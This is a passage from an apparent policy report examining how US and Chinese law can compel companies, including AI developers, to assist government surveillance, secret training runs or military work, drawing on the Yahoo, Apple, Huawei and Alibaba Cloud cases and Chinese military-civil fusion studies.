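On May 9 the court refused to suspend the order, and Yahoo began to comply, so it never paid the fine. On August 22 the court of review also ruled against Yahoo. But both courts rejected the government's argument that a company could not assert its customers' rights, which helped later companies. Zwillinger's firm believes that if Yahoo had lost on this point, nobody could have challenged the surveillance until prosecutors used the results in a criminal trial.

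The court of review published its opinion in January 2009 with Yahoo's name removed, and FindLaw's version still omits it. Officials had told Yahoo's lawyers that they might have to wait 25 years to discuss the case. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about its surveillance, and Yahoo asked the court to open the file. The government soon allowed the company to identify itself. On September 11, 2014, Yahoo announced the release of more than 1,500 pages from the file, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse dates the final batch to 2016.

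Yahoo's lawyers did not see the government's classified appendix until then. It was much longer than the evidence both sides had shared, and it included a secret January 2008 ruling on the procedures they had been trying to challenge. The government had also assured the court of review that it kept no database of information collected incidentally about Americans, which Yahoo could not check. The Intercept (2014), citing the Washington Post, reported that officials used the ruling against Yahoo to press other companies to comply. Schneier, in *The Dangers of Secret Law*, quotes an account of a later challenge in which the court would not let a provider's lawyers, who had top-secret clearances, read two secret rulings that the government cited against them.

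### Immunity for the telephone companies

The lawsuits that worried Yahoo came after the New York Times revealed in December 2005 that the NSA had been intercepting some of Americans' international communications without court orders since shortly after September 11. Customers filed about forty suits accusing AT&T, Verizon and other companies of helping the NSA. In July 2006 a federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss the leading case against AT&T. Because the company had millions of customers, the damages could have run to billions of dollars.

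In July 2008, while Yahoo's appeal was pending, Congress gave the attorney general a way to end the customers' suits against the companies. The law that created section 702 also introduced certificates under section 1885a, which he could use even in suits already under way. For a company that had helped, he had to certify that the president had authorized the program between September 11, 2001 and January 17, 2007 to detect or prevent terrorist attacks, and that the company had received written assurance that the program was lawful, whether or not it was. He could also certify that a company had not helped at all, and if he declared that disclosure would harm national security, the judge could not reveal which ground applied. The judge dismissed the suits in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the customers' appeal in 2012.

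The companies that had relied on officials' word ended up about as well protected as Yahoo, which had insisted on a court order. According to a lawyer for its former chief executive, the regional telephone company Qwest had refused to hand over call records without legal process. It gained nothing from the immunity. A company asked to break an AI agreement might expect Congress to protect it later, but AT&T had to fight for more than two years before Congress acted, and the immunity depended on having the government's assurance in writing. The DPA's immunity clause, by contrast, is in place before the government issues any order.

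### Apple's refusal

In October 2015, federal prosecutors asked James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in the Eastern District of New York, to make Apple bypass the lock on a drug suspect's iPhone. The phone ran an old operating system, so Apple could do this without writing new software. The prosecutors relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". Apple had complied with dozens of similar orders, but this time Orenstein asked for its views before deciding, and it objected.

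The demand in San Bernardino, California, went further. Two attackers had killed fourteen people there in December 2015, and the FBI wanted to open an iPhone that one of them had used. On February 16, 2016, another magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the limits on wrong passcodes, so the FBI could try every combination. The same day, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, published a letter opposing the order and warning that the software could endanger other customers. Apple estimated that writing it would take six to ten people two to four weeks. Its lawyers also argued that forcing the company to write code violated its freedom of speech.

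Orenstein ruled for Apple in the New York case on February 29. Under a 1977 Supreme Court decision, judges must consider how closely a company is connected to the matter, how heavy the burden on it would be and whether its help is necessary. Orenstein found that none of these factors justified the order. His main reason, similar to the one in the steel case, was that Congress had considered what help technology companies must give the police and had not required this kind. He refused to interpret a general eighteenth-century statute as granting that power.

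No higher court settled the question, so Orenstein's ruling binds no other judge. The day before the San Bernardino hearing in March, the government announced that an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. A week later it had the data and withdrew its case. In April it also dropped its appeal in New York because someone had supplied the passcode.

Apple did better than Yahoo partly because the government had a weaker law to use against Apple. Congress had written the Protect America Act for exactly the demand Yahoo received, and had told the secret court to enforce it. The government also found other ways into the iPhones, but it could hardly collect Yahoo's messages without Yahoo.

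Publicity probably helped too. Google, Microsoft and many other companies filed briefs supporting Apple, and outside experts could dispute the FBI's claim that only Apple could open the phone. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI had not consulted all of its relevant specialists before going to court. Yahoo could not have exposed a weakness like that because it was not allowed to see the evidence. Apple could also present its refusal to customers as a reason to trust its phones, while Yahoo's in-house lawyer wrote in 2014 that the company had expected no publicity for fighting. But The New York Times reported that Apple had asked the government to file the San Bernardino request under seal, and the government filed it publicly.

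### A wider law, then a lapse

Section 702 applied to "electronic communication service providers", and in 2022 the secret court decided that one company, reportedly a data-center operator, did not meet the definition. Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. It exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities such as libraries. Critics warned that the wording could still cover a landlord or a repair firm. The Justice Department promised to apply the new definition only to the type of company in the court case, but the statute contains no such limit. A cloud company that rents chips to an AI developer could fall under the wider definition even if the developer did not.

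The same law extended section 702 for only two years. After two short extensions in the spring of 2026, the House failed to pass another on June 11, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported. The section was automatically repealed the next day.

Collection continued anyway, because the secret court had approved a new certification on March 17, 2026, and existing directives remain binding until they expire, possibly as late as March 2027. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the companies keep their immunity in the meantime and that the court can still enforce the directives, citing the 2008 Yahoo ruling on the same problem.

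Some officials were less certain, and one told The Washington Times (2026) that companies could refuse new requests because they would lose their immunity. This seems wrong for a company that was already under a directive, since the law expressly preserves its immunity. The claim is more plausible for a company, possibly an AI developer, that received its first directive after the repeal.

Evidence that companies have refused to comply is thin. The Washington Times reported that some stopped complying when Section 702 nearly lapsed in 2024, but Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) mentions only two that privately warned they would stop. In November 2026 the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the repeal had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only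 Way to Renew Section 702?*.

That month Clayton, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to renew the section before the Democrats took control in January, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that by November 18 Congress had not decided whether to add a renewal to the annual defense bill. If Congress does not renew the section, once the certification expires the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

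### User data, model weights and training

A company that runs a chatbot holds much the same kind of data as Yahoo did. The FBI could use a national security letter to identify an account holder, and a section 702 directive could probably force the company to hand over a foreigner's conversations with the model. Outsiders might not learn of either order for years.

The government could not use either tool to compel the forbidden training run. It can use a directive to demand "all information, facilities, and assistance necessary", but only for collecting foreign intelligence from communications. Training a model collects nothing from a target, and the model's weights are not a target's messages. To compel the run, the government would need another power, such as the Defense Production Act (DPA).

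Surveillance orders may still require a company to change its own systems. Reuters reported in October 2016 that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to scan incoming email on behalf of US intelligence. Yahoo called the article misleading and denied that such scanning existed on its systems. Such a filter and the software the FBI wanted from Apple would both leave the rest of the product largely unchanged, so neither case settles whether a government can force a developer to retrain a model. According to Reuters, Yahoo's security staff had not been told about the software, found it within weeks and at first suspected hackers. Staff at an AI company could similarly notice an unexplained job occupying thousands of chips.

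Yahoo's refusal delayed the surveillance by about six months, about fifteen times the length of the training run in the example. Yahoo could hold out because it risked a contempt fine only after a court had ruled against it. A company that willfully refused a valid DPA order would risk prosecution without such a ruling first.

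## 2014 to 2024: China's intelligence law and the duty to assist

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which took effect on June 28, 2017, requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work, and to protect any secrets of that work they learn. Chinese intelligence officers who want a company's help can therefore invoke a general duty to assist, while an American official has to find a statute that covers the particular kind of help.

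The Government of Canada and Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, point out that China's intelligence law largely put into writing what the agencies already did. In 2005, twelve years before the law took effect, a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison after Yahoo supplied information about his emails (Yang, 2019, *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*).

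### The laws around it

Xi Jinping's government passed or revised a series of security laws from 2014 onward. *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, a guide for foreign businesses by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, treats the National Security Law of 2015 as the framework and the other statutes as rules for particular fields. Several of these laws oblige companies to help the state, and the consequences for failing to do so differ from law to law.

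| Law | What a company must do | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Espionage Law (2014, revised 2023) | Give information and evidence in espionage investigations | Penalties for refusal, including the Data Security Law's fines for withholding data |
| National Security Law (2015) | Support the security agencies, police and military | None of its own; it refers to other laws |
| Cybersecurity Law (2016, amended 2025) | Give the police and state security technical support | In the 2016 version, a fine of up to 500,000 yuan |
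| National Intelligence Law (2017, amended 2018) | Support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work | A warning or up to 15 days' detention, but only for "obstructing" |
| Data Security Law (2021) | Hand over data needed for national security or a criminal investigation | A fine of up to 500,000 yuan |
| State Secrets Law (1988, revised 2024) | Protect state secrets and help investigate leaks | Administrative penalties, or prison for serious leaks |

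A fine of 500,000 yuan is about $70,000, roughly the price of two H100s in 2025. The cybersecurity and data laws make refusal an offense. But the intelligence law, which foreign governments cite most often, has no penalty that clearly applies to a company that simply declines to help.

### What the articles allow

The official Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2017), has 32 articles. Lawmakers amended it and five other laws in 2018, apparently to update the names of government departments. A translation from JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, *中華人民共和国国家情報法* (2026), was updated in March 2026 and lists no later amendment.

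Only the intelligence agencies can use the powers in this law, so an industry regulator that wanted a company to train a model would need a different one. Article 5 defines these agencies as the state security agencies, the intelligence units of the police, and military intelligence. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, directs military intelligence work, and a central national security body sets policy for all intelligence work.

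Article 14 of the law lets China's intelligence agencies ask organizations and citizens for "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either "request" or "demand", and English translations differ. The article doesn't define "necessary" or require a written order, and no court has to approve the demand. Other articles are more specific, such as Article 16, which requires officers to get approval and show identification before they enter restricted premises or obtain files and materials.

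Article 17 lets officers use a company's vehicles, communications equipment, premises and buildings ahead of other users, or requisition them, and install their own equipment there. Afterwards they must return or restore what they took, pay the prescribed costs and compensate for any damage. A data center is a building, so officers could probably claim the use of one. The article does not list computers, although officials might argue that networked servers are communications equipment.

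Article 10 allows intelligence work inside and outside China, and Article 12 lets agencies form cooperative relationships with companies and entrust work to them. Article 7 provides state protection for those who help, but the law has no equivalent of the Defense Production Act's immunity clause to block lawsuits against them. Article 25 does provide compensation, under state rules, for property they lose by helping. In *Hercules*, the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim by the American suppliers of Agent Orange.

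Whether these articles could support the forbidden training run depends on the model's purpose. Article 22 requires the agencies to use science and technology to improve how they screen and analyze intelligence. An order to train a model for sorting intercepted messages would fit that aim and could count as "necessary support". An order to train a model for designing weapons or running factories would be much harder to justify this way. Even so, the Chinese wording is looser than section 702, which lets American officials demand help only with collecting communications.

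### Whether refusal is obstruction

Article 28 punishes anyone who breaks the law by "obstructing" (*zu'ai*) intelligence work. The intelligence agency can recommend that the person's employer discipline them, or the police or state security can issue a warning or detain them for up to 15 days. Serious cases can lead to prosecution. Under China's Criminal Law, obstruction without violence or threats is a crime only if it has serious consequences, and the maximum sentence is three years.

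A company that politely declines a request has not obviously obstructed anyone. The related Counter-Espionage Law supports this reading. According to China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* (2020), the 2014 version of that law required people to give evidence about espionage and said they "may not refuse to do so". The same law dealt with obstruction separately. Chinese lawmakers therefore knew how to forbid refusal explicitly, but they did not include those words in the intelligence law three years later.

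An intelligence officer could reply that withholding essential help does obstruct the work. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, notes that the law neither defines obstruction nor distinguishes it from failure to assist. The law also gives no one an explicit right to refuse. The argument for refusal would weaken further if officers arrived with approval under Article 16 to copy model weights, because locking them out would look like obstruction in the ordinary sense.

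### The dispute over Article 7

Tanner, an American analyst of Chinese policing, sees the law as a move from "defense" to "offense". The Counter-Espionage Law obliged companies to prevent and stop spying against China, while the new law obliged them to help with China's own intelligence gathering. Gu Bin, a law scholar at Beijing Foreign Studies University, disagreed in the Financial Times, arguing that intelligence work under the law must be defensive and that Article 7 doesn't authorize pre-emptive spying.

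Tanner's reading of the scope of intelligence work fits the law's text better than Gu's. Gu's best evidence is Article 11, which requires the agencies to collect information about harm to China's security or interests that foreigners cause, direct or fund, or that people inside China cause together with them. But Article 11 doesn't limit the agencies to that work. Article 2 also has them supply intelligence for major national decisions and protect "sustainable" economic and social development, among other interests. Gathering a foreign company's trade plans could serve those purposes even without a foreign plot.

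The law's drafting history is less helpful. A draft of May 16, 2017 named enterprises, political parties and social organizations among those who must assist, but the final version names only "organizations" and "citizens". Tanner takes this as a concession, though he doubts it gives companies much relief. Carlsson thinks lawmakers chose the general word so that nobody could claim an exception. Her explanation is more natural, since a company is plainly an organization. She thinks the duty also covers a foreign company's Chinese branch, but not its parent abroad.

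Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, had the most to lose from a broad reading. In May 2018 it gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, a 37-page opinion it had commissioned from Zhong Lun. Yang sets out its main claims:

- no law lets the authorities demand a backdoor, a hidden way into equipment;
- Chinese law protects the legitimate interests of businesses;
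- the intelligence law has no territorial jurisdiction over Huawei's foreign subsidiaries and their employees.

The first claim is literally correct, because no article of the intelligence law mentions backdoors. But Article 14 doesn't list any kinds of assistance, so the omission proves little. Lester Ross, a lawyer in Beijing, told Yang that the argument was "disingenuous" because it avoided the question of how Huawei must cooperate. Zhong Lun answered that the law doesn't compel "malicious activities", which would violate the privacy that China's constitution protects.

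For the second claim, Huawei's lawyers could point to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of organizations, and Article 19, which forbids officers to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets. A company could cite both articles when objecting to a demand, but neither lets it suspend the demand while its objection is pending.

The claim about foreign subsidiaries is the weakest of the three. Article 7 has no territorial limit, and The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* describes the duty as applying regardless of geographic boundaries. Even if the law did not cover a subsidiary abroad, it would still bind the parent in Shenzhen. Chinese vice foreign minister Zhang Yesui conceded in March 2019 that organizations must assist intelligence work, but added that China asks its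 companies to obey local law when they operate abroad. That is a policy the government could change without amending the law.

Huawei also had the London firm Clifford Chance review the opinion. In a disclaimer quoted in Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy*, Clifford Chance wrote that readers should not take its review as a legal opinion on how Chinese law applies. The review therefore adds little to the original opinion. *Lawfare by proxy* also questions Zhong Lun's independence because the firm's managing partner is a Party official.

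Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, responded to Zhong Lun's opinion in 2019 by arguing that it wrongly assumes legal limits restrain the Chinese state. Reynolds, in *US Legal Expert*, quotes him as writing that Chinese courts "are an arm of the state" and that no institution may be independent of the Party's leadership. Clarke also argues that the authorities can give orders to a parent company, which can make its foreign subsidiaries comply because it controls them.

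Jeremy Daum, who founded the translation site China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that Article 7 matters less than the debate suggests. He doubts that lawmakers meant it to require active spying, and he stresses that it has no enforcement mechanism of its own. Assistance must also be "in accordance with law", which could include the law on personal information. Yet he accepts that companies would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services. Clarke and Daum disagree about how much the wording matters, but either view implies that repealing Article 7 would change little for a company facing such a request. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023) likewise describes a system in which law doesn't limit the Party's power.

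### Complaining and suing

Article 27 gives individuals and organizations the right to report intelligence officers who exceed or abuse their powers. The body that receives the complaint must investigate promptly and tell the complainant the result, but the article sets no deadline. Nobody may retaliate against the complainant. Tanner suspects that companies may only be able to complain to the intelligence agencies themselves. The text is slightly broader, since it refers to "relevant" bodies, but it doesn't identify them.

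In November 2019, Huawei sent the FCC a reply to Clarke, arguing that a company could sue the government under China's administrative litigation law if officials forced it to install spyware. Huawei cited a public court database with millions of cases in which companies had challenged official acts. Chinese companies do sue government bodies over matters like permits and land, and sometimes win.

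The same litigation law excludes acts of state in national defense and foreign affairs, so a court could refuse to hear a challenge to an intelligence demand. If it accepted the case, it would have six months to give a first judgment. The disputed order would normally remain in force in the meantime, and a twelve-day training run would be over long before the six months ended. Yang quotes an anonymous partner at a Chinese law firm as saying that China "does not have such a litigation path". The company's lawyers would also have reason to be cautious, because regulations from 2016 punish lawyers for statements or actions that officials consider a threat to national security.

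### How much enforcement is public

There appears to be no public case of the authorities punishing a company for refusing to assist under Article 7. Yang found in 2019 that no company was publicly known to have refused such a request, except by leaving China. Zhong Lun's spokesperson said the lack of published precedent was normal because these cases are rare.

The silence has several possible explanations. Suppose the agencies made N demands, companies refused a share r of them, and a share s of those refusals became public. Outsiders would see

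N × r × s

refusals. The result is close to zero if the agencies hardly ever ask, but also if companies always comply or never talk about it. Article 7 itself forbids companies to reveal intelligence secrets, which keeps s low. Empty court records therefore can't show how often the agencies use the law.

Commentators have sometimes relied on the law's text alone. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired*, a 2024 opinion piece in *The Cipher Brief*, claims that China announced in 2017 that it would compel its citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. Article 7 contains nothing so specific. *Safeguarding Our Future*, a June 2023 fact sheet from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, more carefully describes duties to provide access or collaborate, and includes a warning not to rely on it for legal analysis.

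The effects abroad are much better documented. Australia barred Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018, and Sweden did so in 2020. When the FCC (2020) stopped American carriers from spending federal subsidies on Huawei's equipment, it cited Chinese laws that oblige the company to cooperate. The NTIA (2020), which represents the executive branch on telecommunications, supported that reasoning. None of these governments had to show that Huawei had received an order under Article 7. A Chinese AI developer with foreign customers can lose business in the same way, even if it has never helped an intelligence agency.

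### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

The best-known case of China disciplining a technology company over security information involved a different rule. Log4j is free software that many programs use to keep a record of events. On November 24, 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a serious flaw in Log4j to its maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation, an American nonprofit. The flaw let an attacker take control of a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text.

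Fifteen days later, on December 9, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology heard about the flaw from another cybersecurity organization. The flaw became public at about the same time, and attackers around the world quickly began to exploit it. On December 22 Chinese newspapers reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information about cyber threats.

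In its reported notice, the ministry said it had punished Alibaba Cloud for not reporting the flaw promptly to the telecommunications authorities and for not effectively supporting the ministry's work on threats and vulnerabilities. Many people abroad concluded that the company had been punished for telling foreigners first, but the ministry did not mention the National Intelligence Law or any ban on contacting Apache in the notice.

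The rule behind the case had been in force only since September 1, 2021. It gives suppliers of network products two days to report a flaw in their own products to the ministry, which is why people call it the 48-hour rule. If another organization makes the flawed component, the supplier must also inform that organization at once. The rule forbids anyone to disclose an unpublished flaw to foreign organizations or individuals, except the product's supplier. The American fact sheet describes a ban on sharing flaws overseas before Chinese authorities have assessed them, but it leaves out this exception.

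Alibaba Cloud was therefore allowed to tell Apache, but it should have told the ministry as well. It is less certain whether the company also missed the two-day deadline. Log4j was not its product, but its cloud services probably contained the software, and officials could have treated the flaw as one in Alibaba's own products. The notice, as the newspapers quoted it, mentioned no deadline and cited no legal article. The ministry also suspended a partnership instead of imposing a fine, so the company had no penalty to contest. Alibaba Cloud said it had not recognized how serious the flaw was and promised to improve its compliance.

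American officials suggest in their fact sheet that early reports under the 48-hour rule may let Chinese authorities exploit flaws before the public learns of them. Microsoft made a similar argument in 2022, after it saw hackers in China using more previously unknown flaws. The timing fits, but the hackers could have found those flaws themselves. Neither the officials nor Microsoft identified an attack that used a flaw taken from a company's report.

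### Requisition in war and emergencies

The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 covers much more property than Article 17 of the intelligence law, but only after a formal decision. If China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is threatened, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can decide on a general or partial mobilization, and the president then issues the order. If state reserves can't meet the need, military units submit requests for civilian property. Local governments take the property, record it and give the owner a receipt.

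The law covers equipment, facilities, premises and other materials, but exempts homes and household necessities. The government must return what can be returned and compensate the owner for losses. It can compel and fine a company that refuses or delays. The law would plainly cover an AI company's computing cluster. Model weights are harder to classify as this kind of property, though an official who only wanted a copy would have little need to requisition them.

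Mobilization can also change what companies produce. Companies with an assigned task must switch to military goods or expand their output of them, and their suppliers must give this work priority, much as they would under an American rated order. But U.S. officials can place a rated order in peacetime without a special decision by Congress. A Chinese mobilization order would alert foreign governments, so it would be poorly suited to starting a secret training run. China has not announced a mobilization since the law took effect.

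Local officials have requisitioned private property in other emergencies. In February 2020 the city of Dali, in Yunnan province, used emergency powers to take masks in transit to Chongqing, which had more Covid-19 cases. After a public outcry, provincial authorities, not a court, reprimanded Dali and made it return the masks, though it had already handed some out. A company facing a local requisition order might therefore do better to appeal to Beijing than to sue, but it would have no higher authority to appeal to if the order came from Beijing.

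### State secrets

The government would probably rely most on the State Secrets Law to keep a training run hidden. Lawmakers revised the law in February 2024, effective May 1. It covers secrets in science and technology as well as defense and diplomacy, and those at the highest level can stay classified for up to 30 years. Once the authorities had classified the run, the developer would have to restrict who knew about it and protect the files. Unlike an American company, which can ask a judge to review an FBI nondisclosure order, a Chinese company has no comparable way to ask a court to lift the secrecy.

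The law also requires people who work with state secrets to get approval before they travel abroad, and for a period after they resign, the authorities restrict their travel and choice of job. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues offers asylum to whistleblowers, but a researcher who worked on a classified training run might be unable to leave China to claim it.

Under the 2024 revision, officials must also protect "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if leaked. Carlsson thinks this makes it even less clear what people may say. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, adds to the uncertainty by protecting any documents, data or materials that relate to national security and interests. Carlsson expects companies to become reluctant to investigate their business partners, because an ordinary compliance check might turn up something they aren't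 allowed to know or pass on.

Enforcement of these secrecy rules is public, unlike enforcement of Article 7. Zhong Lun's guide describes how state security officials ordered Capvision, a consulting firm that had gathered information on defense, finance and technology for its clients, to correct its practices. It also describes the case of Zhu, a seed company manager who sold parent rice seeds to a foreign buyer. Secrecy officials examined the seeds and classified them as "intelligence", and in January 2024 a court in Hefei sentenced Zhu to eighteen months in prison.

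Chinese criminal law defines intelligence in this sense as unpublished matters that concern national security and interests, and courts ask the secrecy authorities to decide what qualifies. Model weights would fit this definition at least as easily as rice seeds. A note to foreign inspectors might also qualify, even if it gave only the size of a training run and the address of the cluster. The employee who sent it could face a long prison sentence, or the death penalty if the harm was especially serious, and might not learn that the note counted as intelligence until after the arrest.

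## 2015 to 2026: military-civil fusion and China's AI companies

Military-civil fusion is China's national strategy for making civilian technology, firms and research available to the military, and vice versa. It is a Communist Party and government policy, and no statute requires companies to take part. Intelligence officers can cite Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law when they want a company's help, but military-civil fusion gives officers who buy software for the army no similar clause, and they usually offer a contract.

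### From Deng Xiaoping to the current five-year plan

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, trace military-civil fusion to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the term in 2007. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in March 2015, and the 2016 five-year plan devoted a chapter to it. In January 2017 the Party's Politburo set up a central commission, headed by Xi, to oversee it. In *Myths and Realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), written for the Washington think tank CNAS, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai interpret this attention as a sign of worry that earlier reforms had stalled.

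The government's AI development plan of July 2017 applied military-civil fusion to AI. It called for regular coordination among universities, research institutes, companies and the defense industry, and for the use of AI in command, war games and weapons. Three months later the Party added military-civil fusion to its constitution, in a list of strategies for members to carry out. The Party constitution binds Party members, including those who run companies, but it is separate from China's national constitution.

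Officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less in public. The five-year plan for 2021–2025 spoke of "coordinated" military and civilian development in AI and other fields. The Party's proposals for the current plan (2026–2030) call for an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". Xi had already used very similar words in October 2017, so the phrase doesn't signal a new policy. McFaul and colleagues say the reasons for the change in wording are unclear and the goals are the same. One possible reason is that the label had become a liability. In May 2020 the Trump administration ordered officials to refuse visas to some students and researchers from universities that supported the strategy, so Chinese institutions had less reason to advertise their part in it.

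The National People's Congress put a law to promote military-civil fusion on its agenda as early as 2012 and had a draft by the autumn of 2018, but the law made little progress after that and doesn't appear to have passed. Kania and Laskai note that Chinese experts complain about the lack of a law, because the rules a military unit issues locally don't bind anyone outside its authority.

The National Defense Law of 1997 came closest to obliging companies to work for the military. It imposed legal consequences on anyone who "refuses to perform national defense obligations", a phrase officials could in theory stretch to cover a company that turned down military research. But the law did not define those obligations, and few private companies worked for the military in the two decades after it took effect.

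### Seven ways to reach a company

The strategy reaches private companies through several channels, and most of them reward cooperation instead of ordering it.

| Channel | What it means for a company | Compels, pressures or pays |
|---|---|---|
| Military procurement | A contract to supply a product or service | Pays |
| State investment funds | Capital from central or local government | Pays, and creates dependence |
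| Special shares | A small state holding that comes with a board seat | Pressures |
| Party committees | A Party organization inside the company | Pressures |
| Joint laboratories | Shared research with the military or arms makers | Pays |
| Technical standards | Common specifications for military and civilian products | Compels only where a standard is mandatory |
| Control of staff travel | Advice not to go abroad, or a ban on leaving | Pressures, or compels the employee |

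McFaul and colleagues explain that a company that delivers on a public contract can gain access to later contracts that the military awards by invitation, often at better margins than civilian sales. Registered suppliers can also receive subsidies. But the government makes it hard to register. Makers of advanced weapons systems need a special certificate, which only about 1,000 private companies held in 2016. Companies with foreign investors, even from Hong Kong, could not get the necessary licenses when Kania and Laskai wrote. The security company Qihoo 360 gave up its New York listing and relisted in China, apparently to prove its loyalty. If the government could just order companies to serve the military, it would have little reason to screen out so many of them.

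Since 2015, investors have set up more than 35 funds for military-civil fusion, with planned capital of over $68.5 billion. Kania and Laskai warn that some of these funds have claimed more money than they raised, and that some may have passed it back to state-owned arms makers. State capital also reaches AI developers in other ways. In March 2025, Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, raised money from investors linked to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. According to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, leading Chinese developers cover heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. Such a developer may find it hard to turn down a military customer, although no law penalizes it for refusing. In the terms used earlier, the money raises G, the gain from cooperating, and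 the fear of losing it adds to R, the cost of refusing.

A special share, often called a golden share, gives the state more influence than the size of its stake would suggest. ByteDance owns TikTok and develops AI models. In April 2021 an investor linked to China's internet regulator bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. A single director can't outvote the other two, but can learn the company's plans and pass on the government's wishes. The regulator is mainly concerned with online content, and the share alone is not evidence that ByteDance does military work.

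Party committees are much more common. The Party expects any company with at least three Party members on its staff to have a Party organization, and Chinese company law requires the company to provide the conditions for that organization's activities. Having a Party organization doesn't guarantee obedience. Kania and Laskai cite corporate governance research that found even state-owned companies sometimes comply with Party orders only symbolically. Among private companies, the best predictor of compliance was whether the chief executive or the board had political connections.

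Joint laboratories give companies research partners and a route to defense customers. The search company Baidu set one up with China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state-owned maker of military electronics, and their work reportedly included AI for command and control. Huawei has researched 5G networks with a military university.

The Standardization Law, revised in 2017, mentions military-civil fusion and directs the state to adopt suitable civilian standards for the military and convert military standards for civilian use. Most Chinese standards are voluntary, but a company selling to the military has to meet the ones in its contract. A shared standard for chips or data formats would make it easier to move a civilian model onto a military network, but it would not oblige the developer to offer the model.

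Travel control comes closest to compulsion, though it applies to people, not companies. China's exit and entry law lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they think the departure could endanger national security or interests, so they can use it on researchers who have never handled state secrets. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Both measures make it harder for a researcher who objects to a project to take a job abroad or tell foreign inspectors about it, though neither makes anyone work for the military.

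### Two studies of military contracts

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has twice used the Chinese military's purchasing notices to identify its AI suppliers. For *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) collected 66,207 records from April to November 2020, including 18,354 public announcements of equipment contracts. They searched the contract names for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", and found 523 matches. Removing irrelevant contracts, such as those for factory robots, left 343. For the second study, McFaul and colleagues combined keyword searches with language models that sorted the notices, and checked a sample by hand.

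| | 2021 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to November 2020 | January 2023 to December 2024 |
| AI-related contract notices | 343 | 2,857 |
| Suppliers examined | 273, all those named | 338, those with at least two contracts |
| Private or nontraditional suppliers | 166 (61 percent) | 243 (72 percent) |
| Notices that give a price | 60 percent | 73 percent |
| Average price | $240,000 | $170,048 for nontraditional suppliers, $747,340 for state-owned ones |

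The rise from 61 to 72 percent doesn't show that private companies' role has grown, because the two studies counted suppliers differently. The earlier study counted each subsidiary of a state-owned group separately, and these subsidiaries made up about a quarter of its suppliers. The later study credited subsidiaries' contracts to the parent wherever it could, so a group with many subsidiaries counts once. It also left out every supplier with only one contract. Both studies relied largely on what companies disclose about their owners, and McFaul and colleagues expect that many of their "nontraditional vendors" have informal or hidden ties to the state.

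In the earlier study, Fedasiuk and colleagues mistakenly write that private companies won 61 percent of the contracts. Their chart shows that private companies made up 61 percent of the suppliers (166 of 273). The companies' share of the contracts could be higher or lower.

State-owned companies still win most of the contract money. In the 2025 study, they won contracts worth $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for nontraditional vendors and $43.4 million for research institutions. Nontraditional vendors won the most contracts, 764, but received about 26 percent of the money. State-owned CETC alone won 90 contracts. The only nontraditional vendor with 20 or more was iFlytek Digital, a speech recognition company with close ties to the better-known iFlytek.

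Most of the private suppliers are small and specialized, and most of those in the 2021 study had fewer than 50 employees. The leading private companies in the later study sell speech recognition, satellite data and drones, and none is known for training frontier models. Private suppliers' contracts are usually small, but Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016 by a former engineer at a state aircraft design institute, sold the military a complete combat drone, the TB-001. The military had almost always bought this type of product from state-owned companies. Two regional governments had invested heavily in Sichuan Tengden.

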